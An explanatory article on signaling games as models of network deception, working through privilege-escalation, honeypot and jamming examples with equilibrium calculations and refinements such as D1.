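# Signaling games as models of cyber deception: attacker types, defender responses and the limits of two-stage models

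## What is a signaling game, and how does it describe deception on a network?

A signaling game is a model from game theory in which one player knows something that the other does not. The informed player, the sender, does something visible. The other player, the receiver, sees it, draws a conclusion and acts. Economists developed the model to study situations like a used-car sale, where the seller of a good car offers a warranty that the seller of a bad one would find too expensive. Security researchers adopted it because each side in a break-in also lacks information that the other has. A defender watching an account cannot tell who is using it, and an intruder cannot tell whether a server is a working machine or a trap.

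### The order of play

Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, set out the game in four steps, with a computer user as the sender and a network defender as the receiver:

1. Chance draws the sender's type, such as intruder or legitimate user, from a known probability distribution.
2. The sender observes the type and chooses a message. The message can be any behavior that the receiver is able to see, for instance a request for administrator rights.
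3. The receiver sees the message, but not the type, and chooses an action, such as granting or refusing the request.
4. Both players receive payoffs, which may depend on the type, the message and the action.

Deception needs both the hidden type and the visible message. If the defender had to choose before seeing any behavior, the players would in effect move at the same time, and the defender could rely only on how common intruders are. If only one type were possible, there would be nothing to hide. Huang and Zhu note that the game then becomes a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower responds with full knowledge of the payoffs.

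### What the receiver learns from a message

The receiver starts with a prior, p(θ), which is the probability of each type θ before any message arrives. The sender's strategy, σ(m | θ), is the probability that type θ sends message m. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, μ(θ | m), the probability of each type once the receiver has seen the message:

μ(θ | m) = p(θ) σ(m | θ) / Σ p(θ′) σ(m | θ′)

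The sum in the denominator runs over all types θ′, and so gives the total probability of seeing m.

Suppose 10 of every 100 sessions belong to intruders, who open a certain sensitive file in 60% of their sessions, while legitimate users open it in 20% of theirs. Out of 100 sessions, intruders open the file in 6 and legitimate users open it in 18, so a defender who sees it opened should put the chance of an intruder at 6/24, or 25%. The file stays closed in the other 76 sessions, 4 of which belong to intruders, so the posterior probability of an intruder in those sessions is about 5%.

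An intruder who leaves the file alone therefore looks safer than a user about whom the defender knows nothing. In this framework, successful deception is that fall in suspicion from 10% to 5%, and the defender has made no error of reasoning. In a particular case, a sender can mislead a receiver who uses Bayes' rule, but no strategy does so on average, because the rule only redistributes the prior across messages. Averaged over all 100 sessions, the defender's suspicion is still 10%.

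All of this assumes that the defender knows the 60% and the 20%, but in a single encounter the defender sees only one message and can't observe the probabilities behind it. Huang and Zhu acknowledge that a receiver who plays only once cannot carry out the update directly. They instead treat Bayes' rule as a condition that the game's solution must satisfy.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for each player and a set of beliefs for the receiver. Write u_S and u_R for the payoffs of sender and receiver. Three conditions must hold together:

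- After every message m, the receiver's action a\*(m) maximizes Σ μ(θ | m) u_R(θ, m, a), the expected payoff given the posterior.
- For every type θ, the sender's message maximizes u_S(θ, m, a\*(m)), the payoff given how the receiver will respond.
- The posterior μ follows Bayes' rule for every message that some type sends with positive probability.

A player may randomize, but only among options that yield the same, highest payoff.

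The conditions are circular because beliefs and strategies depend on each other. In the file example, if the defender locked out everyone who opened the file, intruders would have a reason to stop opening it. Their rate might fall from 60% to 20%, the same as that of legitimate users. The chance that someone who opened the file was an intruder would then return to 10%, and the defender would lock out nine legitimate users for each intruder. The defender might then relax the rule, and the intruders might start opening the file again. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies and beliefs in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy. Analysts usually find one by proposing a pattern of messages, working out the beliefs and replies that go with it, and checking whether any type would rather send a different message.

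In *Lecture 3*, a set of MIT slides, Wolitzky (2024) sorts these equilibria by how much the message reveals. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message, so the receiver learns the type. For example, legitimate staff might log in with a hardware key while intruders use a stolen password, because obtaining a key would cost them more than the access is worth. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the receiver's posterior belief equals the prior. An intruder might, for instance, keep the same hours and open the same files as the clerk whose account he has taken over.

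Semi-separating equilibria lie between separating and pooling ones. With two types, at least one must randomize. For example, an intruder might imitate a clerk with probability 70% and otherwise go straight to a database that clerks never open. A request to the database then exposes him, while ordinary behavior makes the defender less suspicious but not certain that the user is a clerk. These equilibria are also called hybrid or partially separating. With three or more types, the term also covers cases in which some types share a message and others send different ones.

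### Beliefs about messages that nobody sends

If no sender type would send a particular message in equilibrium, Bayes' rule can't determine the receiver's belief after seeing it, because the rule would divide by the message's probability, which is zero. The receiver still needs a belief about the sender's type, called an off-path belief, and perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not restrict what it can be.

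That freedom has large effects. For example, nobody at a company might log in at night because the security team would assume any night login came from an intruder and lock the account. With no night logins, the team never sees evidence against its belief, so the practice can persist even if most people who wanted to work at night were employees.

In their survey chapter *Signalling*, Kreps and Sobel (1994) explain how far such threats can go. Under the weaker concept of Nash equilibrium, which requires only that each strategy be a best reply to the other, a receiver could deter a message by threatening to "blow up the world" in response. No one would send the message, so the receiver would never have to carry out the threat. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes this threat because it requires the response to be the receiver's best action under at least some belief. It still lets the receiver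 threaten "with beliefs", by assuming the worst about anyone who sends the unexpected message. Signaling games often have many equilibria for this reason, and a security analyst who reports just one has usually made a choice about off-path beliefs, whether or not the paper discusses it.

### Where the model came from

The idea of a type goes back to Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Before then, a game in which players did not know each other's payoffs seemed to lead to an infinite regress. A defender would need a view of what the intruder wants, then a view of what the intruder thinks the defender wants, and so on. Harsanyi avoided the regress by having chance assign each player a type. Each player sees only their own type, but everyone knows the odds. That last assumption is demanding on a network, where the share of sessions that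 belong to intruders is seldom common knowledge between the two sides.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave the classic application, in which workers use education to show employers their ability. In Wolitzky's version, an employer pays a wage equal to expected ability, and a given amount of education costs an abler worker less. For example, workers might have ability 1 or 2, and an amount s of education might cost the less able worker s and the abler worker s/2. If employers treat everyone with less than a required amount of education as low-ability, any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two types. Meeting the requirement raises a worker's wage from 1 to 2, but it costs the less able worker at least 1, so only the abler worker, whose cost is at most 1, meets it.

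Pooling is also possible with the same numbers. If the two abilities are equally common, there are equilibria in which every worker acquires the same amount of education, up to 0.5, and earns 1.5. Employers then learn nothing about ability from education, and workers acquire it only because employers would assume that anyone who did not had low ability.

Spence's signals work because they are harder for some types to send than for others. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies messages that do not affect the payoffs directly, a case known as cheap talk. It shows that in equilibrium the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and that communication is more informative when the two players' preferences are closer. In the standard numerical example, the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the receiver wants an action that matches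 it, and the sender wants an action higher by 1/20. Even with this small conflict, the sender can make at most three distinguishable reports: below 2/15, between 2/15 and 7/15, and above 7/15.

Cheap talk also has an equilibrium in which it conveys nothing. The sender's messages bear no relation to the type, the receiver ignores them, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Kreps and Sobel point out that the standard tests for ruling out implausible off-path beliefs don't help here, because they depend on some types losing more than others by sending a message, and cheap talk doesn't directly reduce any type's payoff. This matters for network models because some assume that a disguise doesn't reduce the sender's payoff either. Changing the text in which a server announces its software takes almost no effort, but keeping up convincing fake traffic takes work, and whether a model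 counts that effort can change what an intruder can infer.

### The two directions of deception

Huang and Zhu take deception to mean either preventing someone from holding a true belief or leading them to form a false one. Attackers and defenders on a network both do this, and a signaling game can model deception by either side once the roles of sender and receiver are assigned.

| | Intruder as sender | Defender as sender |
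|---|---|---|
| Hidden type | Intruder or legitimate user | Honeypot or production machine |
| Message | Behavior on the network | How the machine presents itself |
| Receiver | Defender | Intruder |
| Receiver's action | Permit or restrict | Attack or leave alone |

When the intruder is the sender, he profits from the presence of honest users. A defender who refused every request would stop every intruder, but would also stop the work that the network exists to support. The escalation game, in which a user may ask for higher privileges, assigns payoffs to this tradeoff. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) describes a variant by Mohammadi and co-authors, set on a social network, in which a fake account run by the defenders watches whether another user behaves suspiciously and decides whether to raise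 an alert. The types never separate in that model. In the pooling equilibria, the fake account raises an alert only if the prior probability of an attacker is high enough, because the user's behavior adds nothing to what the defenders already believed.

When the defender is the sender, the main tool is the honeypot, a decoy machine with no legitimate use. Any access to it therefore suggests an intruder, whose actions the defender can then study. Huang and Zhu compare an ordinary defender to a blind person fighting a sighted opponent in a well-lit room. Better detection is like curing the blindness, which is expensive, while decoys are like switching off the light. The honeypot game models how well an intruder can tell honeypots from production machines when the defender can disguise either as the other.

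In each version, only one player has hidden information. The intruder who poses as a clerk knows what kind of network he faces, and the defender who may be running a honeypot knows that the visitor is an intruder. In a real break-in both uncertainties can occur together, and Huang and Zhu later build a longer game in which both players have hidden types.

### Three meanings of "two-stage"

Authors in this field use "two-stage" for three different games, and a result proved for one need not hold for the others.

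Huang and Zhu call the basic signaling game two-stage because a message comes first and a reply second. Pawlick and colleagues call the same game one-shot because the players meet only once. From here on, "one-shot" means any game played once, whether the players move at the same time or in turn.

*Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, by Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, models a defender who first spreads limited protection over many targets at random, as when there are too few air marshals for all flights. The attacker picks a target, and the defender then sends a signal about whether that target is protected, following a rule announced before play began. The defender's own allocation determines the prior, which is left to chance in the basic game. Unlike in the basic game, the defender must also follow the announced rule even when a different signal would be more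 advantageous at the time, which is called signaling with commitment.

In a two-round game, the same parties meet twice, and what happens in the first round changes beliefs in the second. Standard security games assume a single attack with no chance to revise the plan. In *Two-phase Attacks in Security Games*, Nagórko, Ciosmak and Michalak instead model an attacker who makes a preliminary move to learn about the particular defenses in place, then acts on what that move revealed. A defender can also learn by watching a user in the first round, and the resulting posterior becomes the prior for the second. An intruder may therefore pass up an early gain to face a less suspicious defender later.

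## When an intruder poses as a legitimate user, does its behavior give it away?

Suppose an intruder has taken over an ordinary account and wants administrator rights. Legitimate users sometimes need the same rights, so a request alone does not show whether the user is an intruder. In Huang and Zhu's escalation game, a user either requests higher privileges or does nothing, and the defender either permits or restricts the request.

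A legitimate user and the defender each gain r1 if the defender permits the request and lose r1 if the defender restricts it. An intruder gains r2 at the defender's expense if the request succeeds and loses r0 to the defender if it fails. If the user does nothing, both players get zero.

Huang and Zhu leave the payoffs as symbols. To solve the game, we set r1 = 2, r2 = 4 and r0 = 6, and assume that half of all users are intruders. That share is far too high for most networks, but it makes the conflict easy to see.

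| | An intruder requests | A legitimate user requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defender permits | Intruder +4, defender −4 | User +2, defender +2 |
| Defender restricts | Intruder −6, defender +6 | User −2, defender −2 |

### Why the two types never separate

In a separating equilibrium, one type would make the request and the other would do nothing. If only intruders made requests, the defender would restrict every request. An intruder would then lose 6 by making one, so he would be better off doing nothing.

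If only legitimate users made requests, the defender would permit them all. An intruder could then gain 4 by making a request too, so he would copy the legitimate users.

The same reasoning holds for any positive values of r0, r1 and r2. Both types want the defender to grant their requests, and neither loses anything just by making one. In Spence's job market, by contrast, education separates workers because it is harder for less able workers to obtain.

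### How many intruders a defender will tolerate

Let μ be the probability that a user who makes a request is an intruder. The defender's expected payoffs are:

- from permitting: 2(1 − μ) − 4μ = 2 − 6μ
- from restricting: 6μ − 2(1 − μ) = 8μ − 2

Permitting is better when μ is below 4/14, or 2/7, which is about 29%. In letters, the threshold is

μ\* = 2r1 / (2r1 + r0 + r2)

The numerator is the defender's loss from wrongly restricting a legitimate user, which yields −r1 instead of +r1. The rest of the denominator, r0 + r2, is the loss from wrongly permitting an intruder.

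If intruders make up less than 2/7 of all users, there is a pooling equilibrium in which everyone asks and the defender permits every request. With 10% intruders, the defender earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 per user on average. The defender knows that a tenth of the requests come from intruders but permits them all because refusing everyone would earn less.

Above 2/7, that equilibrium breaks down. If everyone still asked, the defender would restrict every request, and both types would prefer to do nothing.

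### What happens when intruders are common

When half the users are intruders, there is a semi-separating equilibrium in which legitimate users always ask and intruders ask only some of the time. An intruder randomizes only if asking has the same expected payoff as staying quiet, which is 0. If the defender permits a fraction q of requests, an intruder expects 4q − 6(1 − q) = 10q − 6 from asking, so the defender must permit 60% of requests. A legitimate user then expects 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4 from asking, which is more than the 0 from staying quiet.

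The defender also has to be indifferent, so intruders must make up 2/7 of those who ask. If intruders ask with probability x, their share of requests is 0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5), which equals 2/7 when x = 0.4.

Out of 100 users, 50 legitimate users and 20 intruders make requests. The defender permits 42 of the 70 requests, including 12 from intruders, and restricts the other 28, including 20 from legitimate users. The defender's average payoff is 0.2 per user. A defender who could recognize each type would permit only legitimate requests and average 1 per user, while legitimate users would get 2 each instead of 0.4. The intruder averages zero in either case, so his ability to hide lowers the others' payoffs without raising his own.

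The outcome depends on the share of intruders as follows:

| Share of intruders | Intruders who ask | Requests permitted | Intruder's payoff | Legitimate user's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 10% | 60% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The defender permits requests at the same rate whether 50% or 80% of users are intruders. This rate has to keep intruders indifferent, so it depends only on their payoffs and equals r0 / (r0 + r2). When intruders make up more of the users, each one asks less often, which keeps their share of requests at 2/7.

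A harsher penalty has a similarly indirect effect. If r0 rises from 6 to 12, the defender permits 75% of requests instead of 60%, and intruders ask 25% of the time instead of 40%. Legitimate users' expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 1.

In this equilibrium, a request lowers the probability that the user is an intruder from 50% to 29%. Every legitimate user makes a request, so the 30 users who stay quiet are all intruders. The defender can't use this information, because the game ends when a user stays quiet, before the defender can act.

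This result also depends on the assumption that every legitimate user wants higher privileges. On a real network most staff never need them, and an intruder who did nothing would blend in with those staff.

### The equilibrium in which nobody asks

The same numbers allow another equilibrium, in which neither type makes a request because the defender would restrict it. This equilibrium requires the defender to hold the off-path belief that a user who makes a request has at least a 2/7 chance of being an intruder. Half of all users are intruders, so the defender can hold this belief without treating the request itself as suspicious.

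Everyone gets zero in this equilibrium. Each legitimate user gets 0.4 less than in the semi-separating equilibrium, and the defender gets 0.2 less per user, while intruders get the same. The company where nobody logs in at night is stuck in a similar equilibrium.

Game theorists have proposed several tests of whether an off-path belief is reasonable. One of them, the intuitive criterion, requires the receiver to put zero probability on any type that would do worse by sending the unexpected message than in equilibrium, even if it got the most favorable reply that any belief could justify. If another type would gain by sending the message to a receiver who reasons this way, the equilibrium fails the test.

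Spence's job market shows how the test works. In the earlier example, where the two abilities are 1 and 2, suppose nobody acquires education and everyone earns 1.5. One worker then unexpectedly acquires education of 0.75. Even at the top wage of 2, a less able worker would net 1.25, less than the original 1.5, while a more able worker, whose education costs half as much, would net 1.625. The employer should therefore conclude that the worker is the more able type, so the pooling equilibrium fails.

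In the escalation game, the intuitive criterion rules out neither an intruder nor a legitimate user as the source of a request. The best reply either could hope for is a permit, which would give an intruder 4 and a legitimate user 2, and both payoffs are higher than the zero they get in equilibrium. The defender may therefore still believe that the request came from an intruder, so the equilibrium satisfies the criterion.

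*Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987) introduced a stronger restriction on off-path beliefs. The related D1 criterion compares the receiver's replies that would make each type want to send the unexpected message. If one type would gain under every reply that would tempt the other, and under some further replies as well, the receiver must rule out the other type.

A legitimate user gains from asking if the defender permits more than 50% of requests, and an intruder gains only if the rate is above 60%. Because only the legitimate user gains at rates between 50% and 60%, D1 requires the defender to believe that an unexpected request came from a legitimate user. The defender would then permit it, users would start asking, and the equilibrium in which nobody asks would fail.

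### How much weight the D1 result can bear

Analysts still use D1 to study deterrence. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), for example, applies it to a defender who sends signals and finds that every pooling equilibrium that passes D1 has the same signal level. In the escalation game, however, D1's conclusion depends on an assumption about what intruders have to lose.

A legitimate user always breaks even at a permit rate of 50%, while an intruder breaks even at r0 / (r0 + r2), where r0 is his loss from a refusal and r2 is his gain from a permit. The D1 criterion removes the no-request equilibrium only if r0 is greater than r2.

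If the two values are swapped, so that r2 = 6 and r0 = 4, the threshold is still 2/7, but an intruder now gains by asking whenever the defender permits more than 40% of requests. Under D1, the defender now attributes an unexpected request to an intruder, so D1 supports the defender's suspicion. If half the users are intruders, the equilibrium in which nobody asks is also the only one left. Legitimate users would ask only if the defender permitted at least 50% of requests, but at that rate every intruder would ask too. At least half the requests would then come from intruders, and the defender would restrict them all.

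This second case is plausible, because an intruder working from another country with a stolen password may lose only access to one account when a request fails.

Even with the original payoffs, the defender concludes under D1 that the request must have come from a legitimate user, and so permits it. But an intruder who expected that reply would gain 4 by making the request too. *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria* (Eső and Schummer, 2009) accounts for this with a test that requires a group of types who gain from the unexpected message whatever the receiver believes about which of them sent it, while no type outside the group gains.

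For games with costly signals like Spence's, their test gives a rationale for the outcome that D1 selects. In the escalation game the two tests disagree, because no group of types satisfies the condition:

- If the defender believes that the request came from a legitimate user, intruders gain from asking too.
- If the defender believes that it came from an intruder, asking brings a loss.
- If it could have come from either, a suspicious defender would refuse, and both types would lose.

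The no-request equilibrium therefore survives.

Wolitzky's slides on MIT OpenCourseWare list other approaches, such as assuming that receivers observe messages with some noise or that players learn from experience what an unusual message means. Adding noise does not help legitimate users here. Suppose 1% of legitimate users and 1% of intruders make a request by mistake. Half of these requests come from intruders, so the defender restricts them and nobody has a reason to make one on purpose. The equilibrium would break down only if intruders made mistaken requests less than 40% as often as legitimate users did. A security team could check this against its own records, which would be a firmer basis for its policy than either criterion.

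### Does the defender need to see the request first?

Huang and Zhu also describe a simultaneous version, in which the defender chooses a policy without seeing whether the user has made a request. Its solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, where each type of user chooses a best reply to the defender's policy, and the defender chooses the best policy given the prior and the users' strategies.

With these payoffs, the simultaneous game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the signaling game. The defender's choice affects the payoffs only if the user makes a request, so deciding in advance to restrict is equivalent to restricting a request when it arrives. With half the users intruders, of whom 40% ask, the defender's expected payoffs are:

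- from permitting: 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.2
- from restricting: 0.5 × 0.4 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.2

As in the signaling game, the defender is indifferent between permitting and restricting requests. The equilibrium in which nobody makes a request also exists, but here it needs no off-path belief, because both policies give the defender zero when there are no requests.

Seeing the message would matter if the defender could also act against users who stay quiet. In the semi-separating equilibrium, every quiet user is an intruder, so a defender who could audit quiet accounts would do so, and intruders would no longer be safe doing nothing. Huang and Zhu's multi-stage model gives the defender more moves of this kind, and an intruder who expects a later round may also have reasons to wait.

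Observation also matters if the user can choose between messages that each get a reply. *Analyzing Defense Strategies Against Mobile Information Leakages* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2019) studies such a game on a phone. Apps can read motion sensors, such as the accelerometer, without asking the user's permission, and a malicious app may be able to infer private information, such as banking credentials, from the readings. In the model, both honest and malicious apps can send normal or suspicious requests for sensor data, which are distinguished by features like their frequency and the amount of data requested. The phone's defense mechanism then allows or blocks the request.

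Kumari and colleagues prove that this game has no separating equilibrium, by much the same argument as in the escalation game: whichever kind of request honest apps used, malicious apps would copy it. When both types send the same kind, the defense blocks it if the prior probability of a malicious app is at least

κ / (β + κ + φ)

Here κ is the loss from blocking an honest app, β is the benefit of blocking a malicious one, and φ is the loss from letting a malicious one through. Setting κ = 2r1, β = r0 and φ = r2 gives the threshold from the escalation game.

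The two games differ above the threshold. A user in the escalation game can avoid a refusal by doing nothing, so intruders ask less often. An app in the sensor game has to send one kind of request or the other, and the penalty for being refused is the same either way. So in some equilibria the defense blocks every app, including honest ones.

Below the threshold, seeing the request lets the defense limit how much data apps ask for. Suppose both types gain more from the extra data in a suspicious request than they lose by processing it. If the defense had to choose one policy for all requests, it would allow them, and every app would send suspicious ones. A defense that sees each request can allow normal ones and block suspicious ones. In one equilibrium, it does this because it believes a suspicious request would probably come from a malicious app, and every app sends only normal requests.

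The model probably understates the value of this restraint. The extra data makes a malicious app's attack more effective, but the model assumes the user's loss, φ, is the same for both kinds of request.

### A fake account that decides whether to raise an alarm

The receiver can also be a decoy, as in the fake-account game mentioned earlier, from *A game-theoretic analysis of deception over social networks using fake avatars* (Mohammadi, Manshaei and colleagues, 2016). The defender runs the fake account, or avatar, to help identify compromised accounts inside a network. The two types of outside user behave alike, so the avatar's alerts depend only on the prior.

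Raising an alert carries a larger penalty than staying silent, so the avatar shouldn't report everyone. But Pawlick and colleagues explain that this penalty is the same whether the user is normal or an attacker. Because it doesn't penalize lying, it gives an attacker no reason to behave differently from a normal user.

For example, if every alert subtracted 1 from the defender's payoff and catching an attacker added 5, the avatar would raise an alert whenever the prior probability of an attacker was above 20%. The defender would need a good estimate of how common attackers are, and could not get it from the avatar's conversation with the user.

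According to the survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021), the avatar also helps the defender by making attackers doubt whether the people they contact are real. But in Pawlick and colleagues' description of the game, only the outside user has a hidden type, so the result about alerts does not include the value of this doubt.

### A jammer that has no need to hide

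Intruders imitate legitimate users in these games because a defender who recognized them would refuse what they wanted. The incentive can disappear if the defender's response is weaker. *Detecting Stealthy Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks* (Ba, Guo and colleagues, 2026) models a drone flying near a swarm whose radio link suffers interference. The drone may be a jammer or a legitimate neighbor whose transmissions leak into the swarm's channel, and either type can transmit at low or high power. The defending drone sees only the strength of its own signal relative to interference and noise. It then either carries on or has the swarm's transmitter double its power.

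As in the escalation game, the defender responds if the probability of a jammer is above a threshold. A more burdensome response raises the threshold, and a larger loss from missing a jammer lowers it. Ba and colleagues define pooling as the two types producing exactly the same signal reading.

The model's baseline settings don't produce that case. The legitimate drone gives a reading of about 3.2 at low power and 0.58 at high power, and the jammer gives 0.52 at low power and 0.12 at high power. The model has no measurement error, so even 0.58 and 0.52 are distinguishable, and every equilibrium without randomization is separating.

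The jammer would also gain nothing by hiding. With data rates in megabits per second, its payoff at low power is about 13.2 if the defender responds and 12.4 if the defender does not. Ba and colleagues measure the jammer's gain as the data rate without interference minus the actual rate. That difference grows when the defender responds by doubling the transmitter's power, and the increase outweighs the jammer's penalty for provoking a response.

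In the simulations, the equilibrium strategy gives the defender a higher payoff than always boosting power, never boosting it or using a fixed signal threshold. At the baseline settings, it has this advantage against a jammer whose signal already identifies it. A test of stealthy jamming would need noisy readings that overlap between the two types and a response that leaves a detected jammer worse off than an undetected one.

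## When a defender disguises machines, what can an attacker infer?

A defender who runs honeypots alongside production machines can disguise a honeypot as a production machine, which may draw an attack. The defender can also disguise a production machine as a honeypot, which may keep attackers away.

*Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* offers a motive for making a real machine look like a honeypot. Attackers avoid honeypots because they expose attackers' methods and make poor bases for further attacks. The disguise might therefore scare attackers off, as a kind of "vaccination".

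### The honeypot game

Carroll and Grosu (2009) model both disguises in one signaling game in *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security*, which was followed by a journal version in 2011. The defender describes each machine as a production machine or a honeypot, truthfully or not. The attacker can then attack, withdraw, or test the machine and act on the result. Pawlick and Zhu (2015) explain in *Deception by Design* that the attacker gives up some payoff to test either kind of machine, but testing reduces his loss if the machine is a honeypot.

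Carroll and Grosu worked out which strategies form perfect Bayesian equilibria. According to *Deception-Based Game Theoretical Approach to Mitigate DoS Attacks* (Çeker, Zhuang and colleagues, 2016), which extends the model, Carroll and Grosu's main result is that camouflage can be an equilibrium strategy. The defender may have no reason to stop disguising machines even when the attacker knows the descriptions may be false.

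Pawlick and Zhu left out the test, which gives a game simple enough to solve by hand. Their example uses these payoffs:

| | Production machine | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker attacks | Attacker +15, defender −10 | Attacker −22, defender +5 |
| Attacker withdraws | Attacker 0, defender +1 | Attacker 0, defender 0 |

The description itself is cheap talk.

### Why the descriptions are no use to the attacker

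In a separating equilibrium, the attacker would know what each description meant, so he would attack the production machines and leave the honeypots alone. The defender would get −10 from each production machine, but would get 1 by giving it the honeypots' description instead, so the equilibrium fails.

It makes no difference whether the descriptions are truthful. If the defender called every production machine a honeypot and every honeypot a production machine, the attacker would infer the opposite of each description, and the defender would again gain by switching descriptions.

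The argument extends to equilibria in which the defender randomizes. If the attacker attacked machines with one description more often than machines with the other, the defender would give every honeypot the description that is attacked more often and every production machine the other. The attacker would then want to do the opposite. So in any equilibrium, he attacks at the same rate whatever the description.

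A label can still give the attacker some information, as long as it doesn't change what the attacker does. For example, in a network of 90 production machines and 10 honeypots, the defender might label all 10 honeypots and 45 of the production machines as honeypots, and the other 45 as production machines. A machine labeled as a honeypot then has a 45/55, or 82%, chance of being a production machine, and a machine labeled as production is certain to be one. At these payoffs both groups are worth attacking, so the labels don't change the attacker's choice.

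Vaccination, which makes production machines look like honeypots, can deter attackers only to a limited extent. If the disguise kept attackers away and had no drawbacks, the defender would use it on every production machine, and attackers could no longer use a machine's appearance to tell whether it was a honeypot. They would then stay away only if the network contained enough real honeypots.

### How many honeypots deter an attack

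Let p be the share of production machines. An attacker who learns nothing from the descriptions expects

15p − 22(1 − p) = 37p − 22

from attacking a machine, and zero from withdrawing. He attacks every machine if p is above 22/37, or about 59.5%, and withdraws from every machine if p is below it. In general, the threshold is L / (G + L), where G is his gain from a production machine and L is his loss from a honeypot.

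Unlike the equilibrium in which nobody asks for higher privileges, these equilibria don't depend on an unusual off-path belief. Suppose the defender describes every machine as a production machine, but the attacker sees one described as a honeypot. If production machines are common enough that he attacks every machine, the equilibrium requires him to attack this one too. Otherwise the defender would protect production machines by describing them as honeypots. If he withdraws from every machine, the equilibrium requires him to withdraw from this one too, or the defender would use the description to draw attacks to honeypots. An attacker who ignores the unexpected description and keeps his prior responds as required in both cases.

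The defender receives p per machine if the attacker withdraws, because each production machine left alone is worth 1 and an unused honeypot is worth nothing. If the attacker attacks everything, the defender receives −10p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 15p. When the attacker switches from withdrawing to attacking at the threshold, the defender's payoff falls from about 0.59 to about −3.9. The attacker's payoff does not jump, because both choices are worth zero to him there.

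| Production machines | Attacker's choice | Attacker's payoff per machine | Defender's payoff per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Withdraw | 0 | 0.20 |
| 50% | Withdraw | 0 | 0.50 |
| 59% | Withdraw | 0 | 0.59 |
| 60% | Attack | 0.20 | −4.00 |
| 70% | Attack | 3.90 | −5.50 |
| 90% | Attack | 11.30 | −8.50 |

Pawlick and Zhu conclude that a defender who can choose any mix of honeypots and production machines should stay as close as possible to the threshold without crossing it. Their analysis implies a mix of about 40% honeypots and 60% production machines, although one sentence puts the target at 40% normal systems, which appears to be a slip. A network with 40% production machines would earn the defender 0.40 per machine instead of 0.59.

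The advice also depends on holding the total number of machines fixed, so that each extra honeypot replaces a production machine. If a company keeps 100 production machines and adds honeypots alongside them, it needs at least 69. Its total payoff is 100 whether it adds 69 or 200, because honeypots in this game cost nothing to run. It would have a reason to stop near 69 only if they cost something.

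When there are enough honeypots to deter attackers, the defender also catches none. The defender receives the payoff of 5 for observing an attack only when production machines are so common that the attacker targets every machine. A security team that wants to study intruders would therefore choose a different number of honeypots from one that wants to keep them out.

Deterrence also requires the attacker to know roughly what share of the machines are honeypots. If the share were 41% but he believed it was 10%, he would attack and lose 0.17 per machine on average, while the defender would lose 3.85. Keeping the share secret may help catch an intruder, but it does not deter him.

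### Why the edge is dangerous

A network with 59 production machines and 41 honeypots has just enough honeypots to deter an attack, and the defender's total payoff is 59. Suppose the attacker then identifies one honeypot, perhaps because someone configured it badly. Of the 99 machines left, 59.6% are production machines, so he attacks them all. He expects a total gain of only 5, but the defender's payoff falls to −390.

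A small error in estimating how much the attacker values a production machine has the same effect. If the machine is worth 18 to him instead of 15, the threshold falls to 55%, and a defender who has set the share at 59% gives him reason to attack.

Pawlick and Zhu also warn about a malicious attacker, who would accept a small loss to inflict a large one. At 59% production machines, attacking costs him 0.17 per machine on average and lowers the defender's payoff by 4.44. To see how much spite it takes, suppose he values each unit of the defender's loss at s. An attack costs the defender p − (5 − 15p), or 16p − 5, so he attacks if

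37p − 22 + s(16p − 5) > 0

The threshold becomes (22 + 5s) / (37 + 16s), where s is the weight the attacker gives the defender's losses relative to his own gains. With s = 0.1, the threshold falls to 58.3%, which puts the network with 59% at risk. With s = 1, the attacker cares about both equally and attacks above 50.9%.

Moving from 59% to 50% production machines as a safety margin lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.09 per machine and deters even the attacker with s = 1. If the defender would otherwise lose 4.44 whenever the attacker is spiteful, the margin is worthwhile once the chance of meeting such an attacker exceeds about 2%.

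### When the attacker can test a machine first

Restoring Carroll and Grosu's test changes the threshold much more than spite does. Suppose a test reduces the attacker's payoff by 3, always identifies the machine correctly, and lets him leave a honeypot without further loss. An attacker who tests and then attacks only production machines has an expected payoff of 15p − 3. This is better than withdrawing if p is above 20%, and better than attacking without a test if p is below about 86%.

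When 59% of the machines are production machines, the attacker now tests every machine and attacks all the real ones. The defender's payoff is −5.9 per machine, worse than if the attacker attacked everything, because the attacker now avoids the honeypots. To deter him, the defender would need more than four honeypots for every production machine.

The cost of the test matters most near the original threshold of 22/37 (59.5%), where the attacker is least sure whether to attack. At that threshold, testing is better than either alternative if it costs less than 330/37, or about 8.9. If it costs more, he never tests, and the original threshold applies again. A defender who can make honeypots harder to check may therefore gain more than one who installs extra honeypots. In practice, tests are also sometimes wrong, and the attacker has to allow for that.

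Çeker and colleagues give the attacker a different intermediate option in their model of denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server so that legitimate users can't reach it. He can attack, retreat, or observe the server at a low rate of traffic. They find that observing is never his best choice. They explain that attacking is better against a production machine, retreating is better against a honeypot, and the game ends before he can use what he has observed.

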